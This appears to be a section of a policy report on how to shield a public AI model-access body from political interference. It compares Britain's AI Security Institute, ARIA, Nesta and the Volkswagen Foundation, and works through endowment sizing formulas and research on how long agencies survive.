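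Private funding would have strengthened the argument that the institute was not a government body, since Howell treated its grants of public money as part of the evidence that it was one. But it would have made the institute much smaller, because the Endowment held about half a year's spending and its investment returns could have paid for only a tiny part of the work. The institute would also have lost its official name, because the statute lets it call itself a "United States" body only in years for which Congress has authorized appropriations.

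An AI broker can take federal money without giving officials seats on its board. The San Diego Supercomputer Center does this as NAIRR's operator, and NSF's director cannot sign a resolution giving away the center's building.

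## Britain's AI Security Institute and ARIA: spending reviews and a statutory guarantee

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute, no board with legal powers and no property of its own, so ministers could close it with an announcement. Yet since 2023 it has outlasted two prime ministers, a change of governing party and the department that first housed it, and its funding has grown. The United States Institute of Peace had a founding statute, a board and a headquarters, but the administration still took it over in about two weeks.

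### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models and gave it £100 million to start work. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. That November, when Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding document was a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, and Parliament passed no law to create it.

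The institute tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with their developers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025), reports that it has tested more than 30 models since its launch. Legally, the institute is a directorate, or division, of a government department. Its staff are civil servants, the department signs its contracts, and it can't take its minister to court.

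Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained his reasons ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would also continue to study whether models could become dangerous without human direction.

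In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute saw the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI. Kyle had narrowed the Security Institute's work without needing anyone's consent, much as the US commerce secretary did when he renamed the American center four months later.

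Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, without a general election. On July 20 he gave Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister, a seat in the cabinet as minister for AI, a post that the law firm Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in Britain. Two days later he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments, which a British prime minister can do without legislation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

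A related announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed the AI Security Institute more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with core parts of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, the institute still described itself online as part of the abolished department.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticized the breakup, arguing that the science department had been a rare example of a reorganization with a clear logic. Sunak had created the department only in 2023. According to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, one of Labour's first decisions in 2024 was to move several digital teams into it from the Cabinet Office. Two years later, responsibility for spreading AI through the public sector moved back to the Cabinet Office, and the AI Security Institute moved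 with it.

The institute's leaders have no fixed terms. Its two directors in November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI, so a Labour government has kept a former Conservative adviser in charge of testing AI models. Jade Leung stepped down as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair. Also in 2026, the White House removed the head of the American center after four days.

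### What a spending review protects

By 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year, compared with about $10 million for its American counterpart. The Treasury set aside £240 million for it in the June 2025 spending review. The review fixed departments' day-to-day budgets for three years, to March 2029, and their investment budgets for four, so the £240 million works out to between £60 million and £80 million a year, depending on how the department spreads it. More exact yearly figures are hard to find because the institute, as a directorate, does not publish its own accounts.

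On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a 50% increase on the funding in the review. The money is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. The announcement did not give a period for the money, so the effect on the yearly budget is unclear. The same package put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

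The settlement lets the institute hire for several years at a time, without the risk of a government shutdown. But it is an agreement between the Treasury and a department, so the institute could not enforce it.

A particular research program can face cuts even when the total research budget is generous. In March 2026 ministers told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the 2025 spending review had given research its largest settlement ever, £38.6 billion (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). At the time, the council that funds particle physics and astronomy was asking scientists to model deep cuts because its large facilities had overspent. Lord Vallance, then the science minister, replied that nobody had decided on cuts and that communication had been terrible.

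Peers also asked Vallance about a ring-fence that had kept the cost of facilities from reducing the money for research grants. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, recalled putting protections in place after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and another member understood that they had ended in October 2025. Vallance answered that there had never been a "hard partition". Officials can remove a ring-fence that is only an administrative practice, and they can later disagree about whether it existed.

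The Edinburgh supercomputer had even less protection. In 2023 Sunak's government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million exascale machine, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. In August 2024, a month after the election, Labour canceled it, along with £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, the national pool of computing power for AI researchers. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without budgeting for them. The university had already spent about £31 million on a building for the computer.

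Ministers restored the project in June 2025, with up to £750 million from the spending review. By then, researchers had lost ten months and the university had paid for an empty building. The part of the AI Research Resource that the previous government had already funded went ahead, including the Isambard-AI computer in Bristol. The new government therefore found contracts much harder, or at least less attractive, to cancel than promises. For an access broker in Britain, how much money the government has committed by the next election matters more than how much it has announced.

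The next general election must take place by August 2029, a few months after the day-to-day budgets fixed in 2025 run out. The Treasury had planned another spending review for 2027. Whoever wins in 2029 will inherit that review's figures and can revise them within weeks, as Labour did in 2024.

### Growth without a statute

The institute survived the same search for savings that stopped the supercomputer, so Labour must have chosen to keep it. It survived partly because the two main parties agreed about it. The Conservatives had founded it, and Labour complained in 2024 that they had not gone far enough in regulating AI companies, so neither party had a reason to treat the institute as the other's project. The American institute, by contrast, began 2025 as a holdover from President Biden's administration.

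The institute's usefulness to ministers probably counts for more. Britain wants a say in how the leading AI models develop, but it does not control the companies that build most of them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping the country in touch with the United States and China. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to make AI its central subject. In an October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) gave the institute a significant part in that work and praised its "over a hundred exceptional technical experts".

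The American center also survived 2025 because it was useful, but Washington can get much of the same expertise elsewhere, especially from the National Security Agency. The British government has cyber and defense specialists, who work with the institute, but no other team of similar size that tests frontier models. Replacing the institute would be slow and expensive, which protects it from an indifferent government better than most legal provisions would.

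No British government has yet wanted the institute closed or silenced, so none of this has faced a hard test. The most likely conflict would be over a report that embarrassed a company whose investment ministers were seeking. The government now depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for the biosecurity lab's credits and for access to models. The institute also sits beside a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Vallance, which promotes growth and the use of AI in public services. Leung advises the taskforce on security and is the institute's vice-chair, so she may bring the institute's warnings to people who can act on them. But the two bodies would answer to the same office even if the taskforce wanted a product in hospitals next month and the institute had found a flaw in it.

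The American and British AI testing bodies thus both moved closer to the head of government in 2026. The British government published its decision the same day, whereas reporters learned of the American arrangement from former officials. Publication makes the British change easier to scrutinize but not easier to prevent.

### A threat from another government

The White House caused the most serious interruption to the institute's work so far. In September 2026 it asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute regained access after 17 days. At the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session on July 8, the chair, Liam Byrne, had already told Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular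 advanced models "in recent weeks". Narayan replied with a plan to make Britain less dependent on foreign suppliers, mainly of chips.

No arrangement within the British state could have ensured that the institute kept receiving those models. It had funding, staff and ministers' support throughout, but it could not test a model that a company in California declined to send. Seventeen days is a long time in this work, because the point of testing before release is to find problems while the developer can still fix them.

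A law could ban the sale of frontier models in Britain until the institute had examined them. Developers would then have a commercial reason to insist on giving the institute access, and could cite the law when the White House objected. But a company facing both the British ban and an American request to withhold access might release its model later in Britain, or not at all. Britain's market is large enough to make this costly, but probably not large enough to make a developer defy a direct order from its own government.

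Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and to do more research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. The institute already publishes Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations that several other governments' institutes use. Because the code is open, those users could keep and develop it if a future government closed the institute, but they couldn't do the same with its secret test results or its staff's knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that the wider role would need a political decision to extend the institute's mandate, and that it could overstretch the technical staff.

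### The promised statute

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* uses media reports to describe the bill that officials were then drafting. The bill would have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not manage day to day. In January 2025 the government repeated the plan for the institute to a Commons committee, saying that a "statutory footing" would strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

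The bill never appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. When a member of Parliament asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister's reply in *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025) didn't mention the institute and restated the policy that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) gave much the same answer and added that the institute's role was to build evidence for the government's decisions.

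Two proposals are often confused in this debate. One would give the institute its own legal existence, so that a minister could not close it or rewrite its purpose by letter. The other would give the institute, or a regulator, the power to demand models from developers. Parliament could pass either without the other. The government's promise of January 2025 concerned the first, but parliamentary committees have mostly pressed for the second.

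In May 2024 the Commons science committee, under a Conservative chair, wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, Wired-Gov reported. Doing so would have needed no legislation, and it is one of the few ways to put pressure on developers through a body without powers. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator able to enforce the rules.

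The most detailed report came on November 18 from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and stop a release. None of the ten concerns ministers' control over the institute itself. Even if Parliament filled every gap, a future prime minister might still be able to merge the institute into another office or change its leaders, depending on which body held the new powers.

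The committee had its own reason to want clearer accountability. In a September letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet and had then offered a date when members were away. Since July his committee has overseen the business department, while the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. A statutory body would normally lay its own annual report and accounts before Parliament, and its chief executive would answer for its spending.

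Ministers have not committed themselves to a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying at Labour's conference in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which a lawyer quoted in the article called an overstatement. The argument also doesn't address the institute's problem, because the models the institute most needs to see come from abroad. On October 12 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, so its answer to the November report is due in January 2027.

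The case for waiting to legislate doesn't explain why the government dropped its promise to give the institute a legal existence. That case is reasonable for powers of compulsion, since developers may show more to researchers than to an inspector who could fine them, and a bill that tried to settle every question about AI at once could take years. Giving the institute a legal existence would have been a much smaller step and would not have threatened any company.

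### The Alan Turing Institute's grant

Legal separation from government also has limits. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity that five universities and a public research council founded in 2015. Its trustees run it and ministers can't dismiss its chief executive, but it depends heavily on public money, including a five-year grant of £100 million that began in 2024.

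In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair of the trustees. He wanted the institute to put defense and national security first, suggested this might require new leaders, and warned that the government could review its longer-term funding. In August some staff complained to the charities regulator that the institute was at risk of collapse if it lost the funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure in September.

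The grant's funder, UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most public research money, then reviewed the institute and published the outcome in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel recognized excellent science but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended external scientific scrutiny, board seats for important stakeholders, and a single mission with national resilience, security and defense at its core. The institute had until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would examine.

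Some of these criticisms look fair, and a funder is entitled to ask what it gets for £100 million. Staff and researchers had complained about the institute's direction before Kyle did, so it is difficult to separate proper oversight from political pressure here. But Kyle got most of what he had asked for without changing a law, appointing a trustee or canceling a payment. The trustees could have refused only if they had been ready to run a much smaller institute on other income. If an AI broker became a charity, a minister could not close it by announcement but could still redirect it through the grant letter.

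### ARIA's ten years

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research that might lead to breakthroughs, has the strongest legal guarantee of the British bodies. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created it as a corporation separate from any department. The act lets the secretary of state dissolve ARIA by regulations, but not until February 2032, ten years after the act passed. Ministers wanted to give the agency time because such projects often fail and the successful ones may take a decade to show results.

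The clause restrains ministers but not Parliament. Most statutory bodies can be closed only by another act. ARIA's founding act also gives ministers a quicker way to close the agency, but they cannot use it for the first ten years. Until 2032, a government that wants to close ARIA has to pass a new act, and the present act cannot prevent this because no British Parliament can bind its successors. Passing an act takes months, and the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but a government with a large majority could still close ARIA well before 2032.

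The act guarantees ARIA's existence but not its income. It allows the secretary of state to make grants to the agency, with conditions, but does not require any particular amount. The £800 million that ministers promised for ARIA's early years came from budget decisions outside the act. A hostile minister could cut the grant to almost nothing, leaving ARIA in law but able to do hardly any work, like the Office of Technology Assessment after Congress stopped funding it. Ministers also appoint ARIA's chair and can give the agency directions on national security.

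ARIA's legal form would still have helped the AI Security Institute in July 2026. When Burnham abolished the science department, ARIA remained the same legal entity, with the same contracts and property, whichever minister paid its grant. If the institute had been a statutory corporation like ARIA, it would have held its agreements with developers itself, and moving it into the prime minister's office would have required legislation. Its statute could also have listed its duties, so that Kyle could not have dropped a subject by letter.

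If Parliament passed such an act in 2027 with a ten-year clause, ministers could not close the institute on their own until 2037, a period that would include at least two general elections. The clause would cost the present government nothing, so it would be easier to obtain than money. But it would do little to protect the institute from a later government determined enough to cut its funding before closing it.

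A legal duty to fund the institute would give it limited protection. In 2015 Parliament made it a legal duty to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, but the act only required the government to explain a missed target to Parliament, and it ruled out enforcement in the courts. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5 percent without repealing the act. A British funding duty would need the same fixed sum, payment date and right to sue as an American mandatory fund, and the Treasury would resist all three. A multi-year grant agreement with part of the money paid at the start is more attainable, and would give the institute some cash of its own when a new government reopened the spending review.

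## Nesta and the Volkswagen Foundation: endowments created by governments

ARIA's statute leaves the agency's income to ministers. An endowment secures an institution's income by giving it invested capital of its own, and the institution lives on the returns. Once a government has handed over the capital, a later government can't cut off that income simply by not voting the institution money. Britain and West Germany each created a research funder this way, and both funders still have their capital decades later.

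### Lottery money under a minister's control

The Labour Party proposed a National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (NESTA) before it won the 1997 election, according to Times Higher Education's *Government plans Pounds 15m fund* (1998). Parliament created it in 1998 with money from the National Lottery. By Nesta's own account, the lottery provided £250 million and another £75 million over five years from 2006. The founders wanted NESTA to back risky inventions over the long term, regardless of "shifts in the political wind". In 2001 it had an income of about £10 million a year from an endowment that UK Fundraising (2001) put at £200 million.

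NESTA's endowment meant it didn't have to ask for money every year, but at first a hostile minister could still control it in other ways. The culture secretary appointed its trustees. Under the *National Lottery Act 1998*, NESTA needed a minister's approval to spend the endowment's capital, and it had to obey directions about its investments and staff costs. If it disobeyed, the minister could demand a payment as large as the whole endowment.

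The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in 2010 set out to reduce the number of public bodies. It decided that NESTA did valuable work but did not need to belong to the state. A new act let ministers abolish listed bodies by order, so NESTA's founding statute gave it little protection. On April 1, 2012, the public body ceased to exist. A charity called Nesta took over its staff, and a separate charitable trust took the endowment, then worth £321 million. The charity is the trust's only trustee.

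The government could have asked Parliament to return the money to the lottery fund, but it left the money alone partly because ministers liked NESTA's work. According to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum* (2012), NESTA had invested most of the endowment in government bonds, and moving them out of the public sector would have raised the official figure for public debt. The new trust therefore stayed inside the public sector for statistical purposes. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Public Bodies (Abolition of the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts) Order 2012*, a minister promised that the Treasury would not try to control how the trust spent its money.

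### What Nesta did with its freedom

Nesta's board now chooses its own members. Ministers kept only the right to appoint a "Protector", who checks that the trust follows proper procedures and can report serious concerns to them and to the charities regulator. The first Protector's term ended in March 2022. Three years later, ministers had still not appointed a successor because the responsible minister kept changing, according to the Nesta Trust's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The first Protector, a lawyer, has carried on under another title.

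In March 2025 the trust held £418 million in investments and cash. Over the previous year it had spent £36 million, mostly on transfers to Nesta, and received £17 million of investment income and £13 million of gains. British consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2012, so the £418 million buys slightly less than the original £321 million did. The trustees may not let the fund fall below £260 million under the trust deed, but inflation reduces the real value of that minimum every year.

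The endowment pays for only about half of Nesta's work. Nesta spent almost £74 million that year, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history NESTA* lists £15 million of income from government contracts. A government that disliked Nesta could stop giving it contracts, but Nesta would survive without them.

Nesta's mission has changed several times. It first supported talented inventors and artists. In the mid-2000s it turned to venture capital and innovation policy, after 2012 to social problems, and more recently to three missions concerned with childhood, health and the environment. Most of these changes followed the arrival of a new chief executive. Nothing in Nesta's history suggests that ministers forced the changes, but they did not prevent them either, and the first big change came while the government still appointed the board. The trust's purposes are broad enough to cover nearly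 anything innovative and charitable. An AI access broker with equally broad purposes could become a consultancy within 20 years and stop providing access to models.

### A carmaker with two claimants

The Volkswagen Foundation exists because the West German federal government and the state of Lower Saxony both claimed to own Volkswagen. The Nazi Party had founded the company, and after the war the British occupation authorities left it under federal trusteeship but state administration. In the late 1950s the federal government wanted to sell the company to the public. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had made West Germans anxious about their country's science, and a journalist campaigned for the proceeds of the sale to go to a research foundation.

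*Philanthropication thru Privatization* (Salamon, 2014) describes how the foundation settled the ownership dispute. The two governments agreed to sell 60 percent of the shares, keep 20 percent each, and give the new foundation the proceeds of the sale and the yearly profits on the shares they kept. The foundation began work in 1962 and has never belonged to the carmaker.

The terms were less generous than they sound, because the government sold the shares for perhaps a seventh of what the market soon paid for them and then borrowed the foundation's capital for 20 years at 5 percent interest. The foundation started with the equivalent of just over €0.5 billion. By June 2026 it had €4.3 billion, according to its investment statement, *Vermögensanlage* (2026). Inflation accounts for much of the increase. The foundation pays for grants only out of current income and puts some of that income into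 reserves to preserve the capital's real value.

### What the German governments kept

The federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint seven of the Volkswagen Foundation's 14 board members for five-year terms, and neither government may give them instructions. Under the statutes that the foundation adopted in March 2025 (Volkswagen Foundation, 2025), each government can dismiss one member at any time without giving a reason. Lower Saxony can dismiss the chair, and the federal government can dismiss the first deputy. Those two members can each veto a change to the statutes.

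The voting rule weakens government control of the foundation. A resolution needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or ten if everyone votes, so the seven members appointed by one government can't pass anything without votes from the other government's appointees. Different parties have often led the two governments. Salamon found that the two governments have filled at least half the seats with scientists. Both governments' audit offices can inspect the accounts, but a federal court barred the federal audit office from dictating how the foundation chooses its grants.

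The Volkswagen Foundation's purpose, promoting science and technology in research and higher education, has lasted through every change of government since Konrad Adenauer was chancellor. Its statutes forbid any change to the essential content of that purpose, but the topics it funds do change. Recent programs include professorships for US-based scholars who want to work in both the United States and Germany, and AI research groups in Lower Saxony.

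Politicians have the most influence over the money reserved for Lower Saxony, which funds the zukunft.niedersachsen program. The Volkswagen Foundation's annual report (2025) records €309.6 million in grants that year, with €202 million going to this program and €107.6 million to general funding. The state's science ministry recommends how to use the program's money, and the foundation's board decides. According to the *History & Financing* page on the program's website, the money must add to an institution's basic budget, not replace it. Without that rule, the state could cut its universities' budgets and leave the foundation to fill the gap.

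Most of the program's money comes from dividends on Lower Saxony's Volkswagen shares, which vary far more than the income from the endowment. Grants under the program rose from €149 million in 2021 to €619 million in 2024, after a special dividend from Porsche's stock market listing, and then fell by two-thirds. General funding stayed between €89 million and €111 million throughout. Salamon reports a worse experience in Belgium, where the King Baudouin Foundation has to renegotiate its share of lottery revenue every five years and has twice gone a year without it. A broker that is offered either capital or a share of some future revenue should usually take the capital.

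### How large a fund must be

Suppose an access broker spends $10 million a year, about the same as the American testing center's appropriation, and its investments return 5 percent a year after inflation. If its costs rise only with inflation, it needs a $200 million endowment to cover its spending without reducing the capital.

If costs grow 3 percent a year faster than inflation, the capital has to grow by 3 percent too. Only the remaining 2 percent of the fund is available to spend, so the broker needs $500 million. In the first year the fund earns $25 million, of which $10 million pays the bills and $15 million stays invested. The general formula for a permanent fund is:

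F = C / (r − g)

F is the size of the fund, C the first year's costs, r the real return and g the real growth rate of costs. The formula assumes that the broker pays each year's costs at the end of the year. As g approaches r, the required fund grows without limit, and if g reaches r, no finite fund lasts forever.

A broker could instead plan to use up its capital over a fixed number of years, n. This is called spending down, and the formula becomes:

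F = C × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ] / (r − g)

At constant costs, a 15-year fund needs about $104 million. When g equals r, the formula would divide by zero, so the amount needed is instead nC / (1 + r), or $143 million over 15 years. These amounts are proportional to the annual budget, so a broker that spends $100 million a year needs ten times as much.

| Real growth in costs per year | $10 million a year, forever | $10 million a year, for 15 years | $100 million a year, forever | $100 million a year, for 15 years |
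|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $104 million | $2 billion | $1.04 billion |
| 3% | $500 million | $125 million | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 5% | Impossible | $143 million | Impossible | $1.43 billion |
| 10% | Impossible | $202 million | Impossible | $2.02 billion |
| 20% | Impossible | $427 million | Impossible | $4.27 billion |

A mistake about future costs affects a 15-year fund much less than a permanent one. If costs grow by 3 percent a year instead of staying flat, the permanent fund has to be two and a half times as large, but the 15-year fund has to be only a fifth larger.

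The 5 percent return is optimistic for a fund meant to last. The Volkswagen Foundation's general funding comes to about 2.5 percent of its capital, and at that rate a broker would need $400 million to spend $10 million a year. Nesta's trust spent almost 9 percent of its capital in its latest year. At that pace, it would run out of money in about 18 years even with a 5 percent real return, unless the floor in its deed stopped the spending first.

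An endowment is also vulnerable to early losses. If a $200 million fund lost a quarter of its value in a market crash in its first weeks, the remaining $150 million would earn $7.5 million a year. A broker that kept spending $10 million a year would exhaust the fund in about 28 years. To prevent this, its trustees would have to cut the budget early, while the broker was still hiring.

### Why computing costs decide the answer

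Most research funders can assume that their costs will grow slowly, because they mainly pay salaries. An access broker also pays for computing, and the amount its users need can double in a year. Falling computing prices offset part of the increase. If the need doubles each year while the price falls by 30 percent, the bill grows by 40 percent a year (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). At that rate, a 15-year fund with a first-year computing bill of $10 million would need $2.1 billion, and the bill in the last year would be $1.1 billion.

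No government would endow a small broker on that scale, so the broker would have to limit its spending and pay for a shrinking share of the work. If it kept spending $10 million a year while the need grew as in this example, by the fifteenth year it could cover less than 1 percent of the bill, even though its accounts would look healthy. When its founders choose a growth rate, they are therefore also deciding how close to the frontier the broker's users will be able to work.

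Funding salaries and computing separately helps. If $6 million of the $10 million budget pays for staff and other slow-growing costs, and these rise by 2 percent a year in real terms, a $200 million endowment covers them permanently. The other $4 million, for computing, could come from yearly appropriations and developers' donations. A hostile government could still cut off the public share of the computing money, but the broker would keep the staff who know how to run the service and could look for computing time elsewhere. This seems a better use of $200 million than an endowment for the whole budget that assumes flat costs.

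### Raising the capital at once

The most practical objection is that legislators will not hand over that much money at once. A $200 million endowment would equal 20 years of the testing center's present appropriation, and the politicians who voted for it would get little credit for work done after they left office.

Nesta and the Volkswagen Foundation avoided this problem because their capital never came out of an ordinary budget. The same is true of the German environmental foundation DBU, which received €1.28 billion from the sale of the state steelmaker Salzgitter and now has €2.93 billion, according to DBU (2025). Salamon counts more than 500 foundations that grew out of public or partly public assets. An Italian one got its money from the settlement of a lawsuit over a chemical disaster, and the California Endowment got its money from a nonprofit health insurer's conversion into a company.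 A large settlement with an AI developer, or a nonprofit developer's conversion, could fund a similar endowment, but a broker can't plan on either. By Salamon's estimate, at most a tenth of privatizations have produced a foundation, and the American examples took years of campaigning.

A government can also pay in installments, as Britain did with the £75 million, but a later government could cancel any that remained unpaid. Or it can borrow the capital back, as West Germany did, and pay interest each year while keeping the use of the principal. A hostile government would then have to default on a debt to stop the payments, a much more serious step than leaving a line out of a budget. However, government bonds pay less than shares. At a real return of 2 percent, it takes $500 million of bonds to provide $10 million a year permanently. The bonds should be ordinary ones that the broker can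 sell, since a government could more easily cancel a special bond that only the broker held.

### Money that sits idle

Another objection is that a government ties up $200 million to fund $10 million of work a year, while researchers need computing time now. Economically, the money isn't idle, because it finances companies or the government's own borrowing until the broker needs it, but that doesn't help researchers whose applications the broker turns down today.

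The objection is especially strong for AI. If the next ten years matter most for how people learn to test and control these systems, money reserved for the 2060s would be better spent sooner. Spending down the endowment largely solves this problem. At constant costs, $104 million of the $200 million pays for the first 15 years, and the other $96 million pays only for later years. A government with $200 million could therefore give a 15-year broker almost twice the yearly budget, and the broker would still outlast three presidential terms. The drawback is that staff start to leave near the end, when they can see the money running out, so the trustees would need to look for new funding several years before the last payment.

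### Money that escapes review

In the 2012 debate on Nesta, the Labour peer Baroness Hayter objected that the endowment came from the public's lottery tickets, but after the change neither the public nor its elected representatives would have any say over it. Before the change, Parliament could ask about NESTA's priorities and effectiveness. The Protector could check only whether the new charity spent the money properly, not whether it could have spent it better. The minister replied that charity law would apply and that the charity would appoint its own trustees, which largely conceded Hayter's point. She added that there were no plans to present the Protector's reports to Parliament.

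Nesta's later changes of direction partly support Hayter's objection, because nobody outside the organization had to agree to them, though each may have been sensible. The German foundation is less open to the objection, since elected governments choose its board and public auditors read its books, but this gives politicians more influence. A spend-down fund would also address the objection, because the broker has to persuade someone to refill it when the money runs out, and legislators can then judge 15 years of work instead of one year's budget request. In the meantime, a narrow purpose in the founding deed would help, because the regulator or a court could stop trustees who departed from it.

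Capital doesn't protect a broker from people who gain control of its board, as happened at the United States Institute of Peace. Nesta would be exposed to the same risk, because one board runs both the charity and the trust.

### What an endowment can't buy

An endowment can pay for computing time, access to commercial models at the normal price, and staff to study models whose developers have published the weights. It also makes a broker less dependent on donated credits, and so freer to publish a report that annoys a donor. But it doesn't give the broker a right to examine a model. Developers don't sell early access to unreleased models, and they can refuse even a well-funded broker, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September 2026.

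## How the protections compare, and what they cost in accountability

How well a protection works depends on who threatens the institution. A President acting alone can dismiss people and withhold money, and a President whose party controls both houses can also change the law. An indifferent legislature may never vote funds. A hostile head can weaken the institution from inside while obeying the letter of its statute.

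| Protection | Hostile President alone | Hostile President with both houses | Indifferent legislature | Hostile head inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Partial: prevents closure by memorandum, but the National Science Board lost all its members | Weak: the public broadcasting act is still law, but the corporation is gone | Partial: NSF continues, but without the budget Congress once authorized | Partial: courts held the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to its duties (one case) |
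| Fixed terms | Weak if the President appoints: science board, Federal Trade Commission | Weak, for the same reason | None: they bring no money | No case; a fixed term could keep a hostile head in place |
| Advance money | Strong: public broadcasting (one case) | Weak: Congress canceled it (same case) | Strong, for as long as the advance lasts | None: the head can leave it unspent (inferred) |
| Mandatory money | Strong for PCORI, which no President has attacked | Weak: Congress nearly halved the consumer bureau's maximum | Strong until it expires | Weak if the head must request it |
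| Endowment | Strong with independent trustees (untested) | Probably strong with independent trustees (untested) | Strong: Nesta, Volkswagen Foundation | Weak: new leaders ordered the Institute of Peace's Endowment emptied |
| Private legal form | Mixed: public broadcasting kept its directors, the Institute of Peace lost its own | Weak if the body lives on public money | Little, unless it has other income | Weak: Institute of Peace |

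Much of this evidence is thin. The row on advance money is based only on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. PCORI's good record may be due as much to its low-profile subject as to its funding. No government in these cases tried to take an endowment from trustees it did not control. The protections were also used in combination, so it is hard to attribute a body's survival to any one of them.

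Most forms of secure funding protect an institution from an indifferent legislature. The safest money against a united, hostile government is money the Treasury has already paid out. No kind of funding does much to protect an institution from a hostile head of its own, so who appoints the head matters at least as much as where the money comes from.

These institutions are also a poor sample, because most of them were included for having been through a fight. We can't infer from them how long an ordinary public body lasts, but political scientists have measured that.

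### How long American agencies last

In 1976 Herbert Kaufman looked at 421 government agencies and found that only 27 had ended. He compared the agencies existing in 1923 with those existing in 1973, so he missed any that Congress or a President had created and closed in between. For decades many scholars believed that agencies almost never end.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected this by using the government's official manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, although the article gives 62. He then estimated how different conditions changed an agency's risk of ending in a given year:

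- A President from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67 percent.
- The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress.
- Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

Agencies were most at risk when one party had controlled the whole government at their creation and the other party now did. Lewis puts the increase in risk at 236 percent, apparently by adding the separate effects. Effects multiply in a Cox proportional hazards model, the kind he used, so his coefficients imply closer to five times the normal risk.

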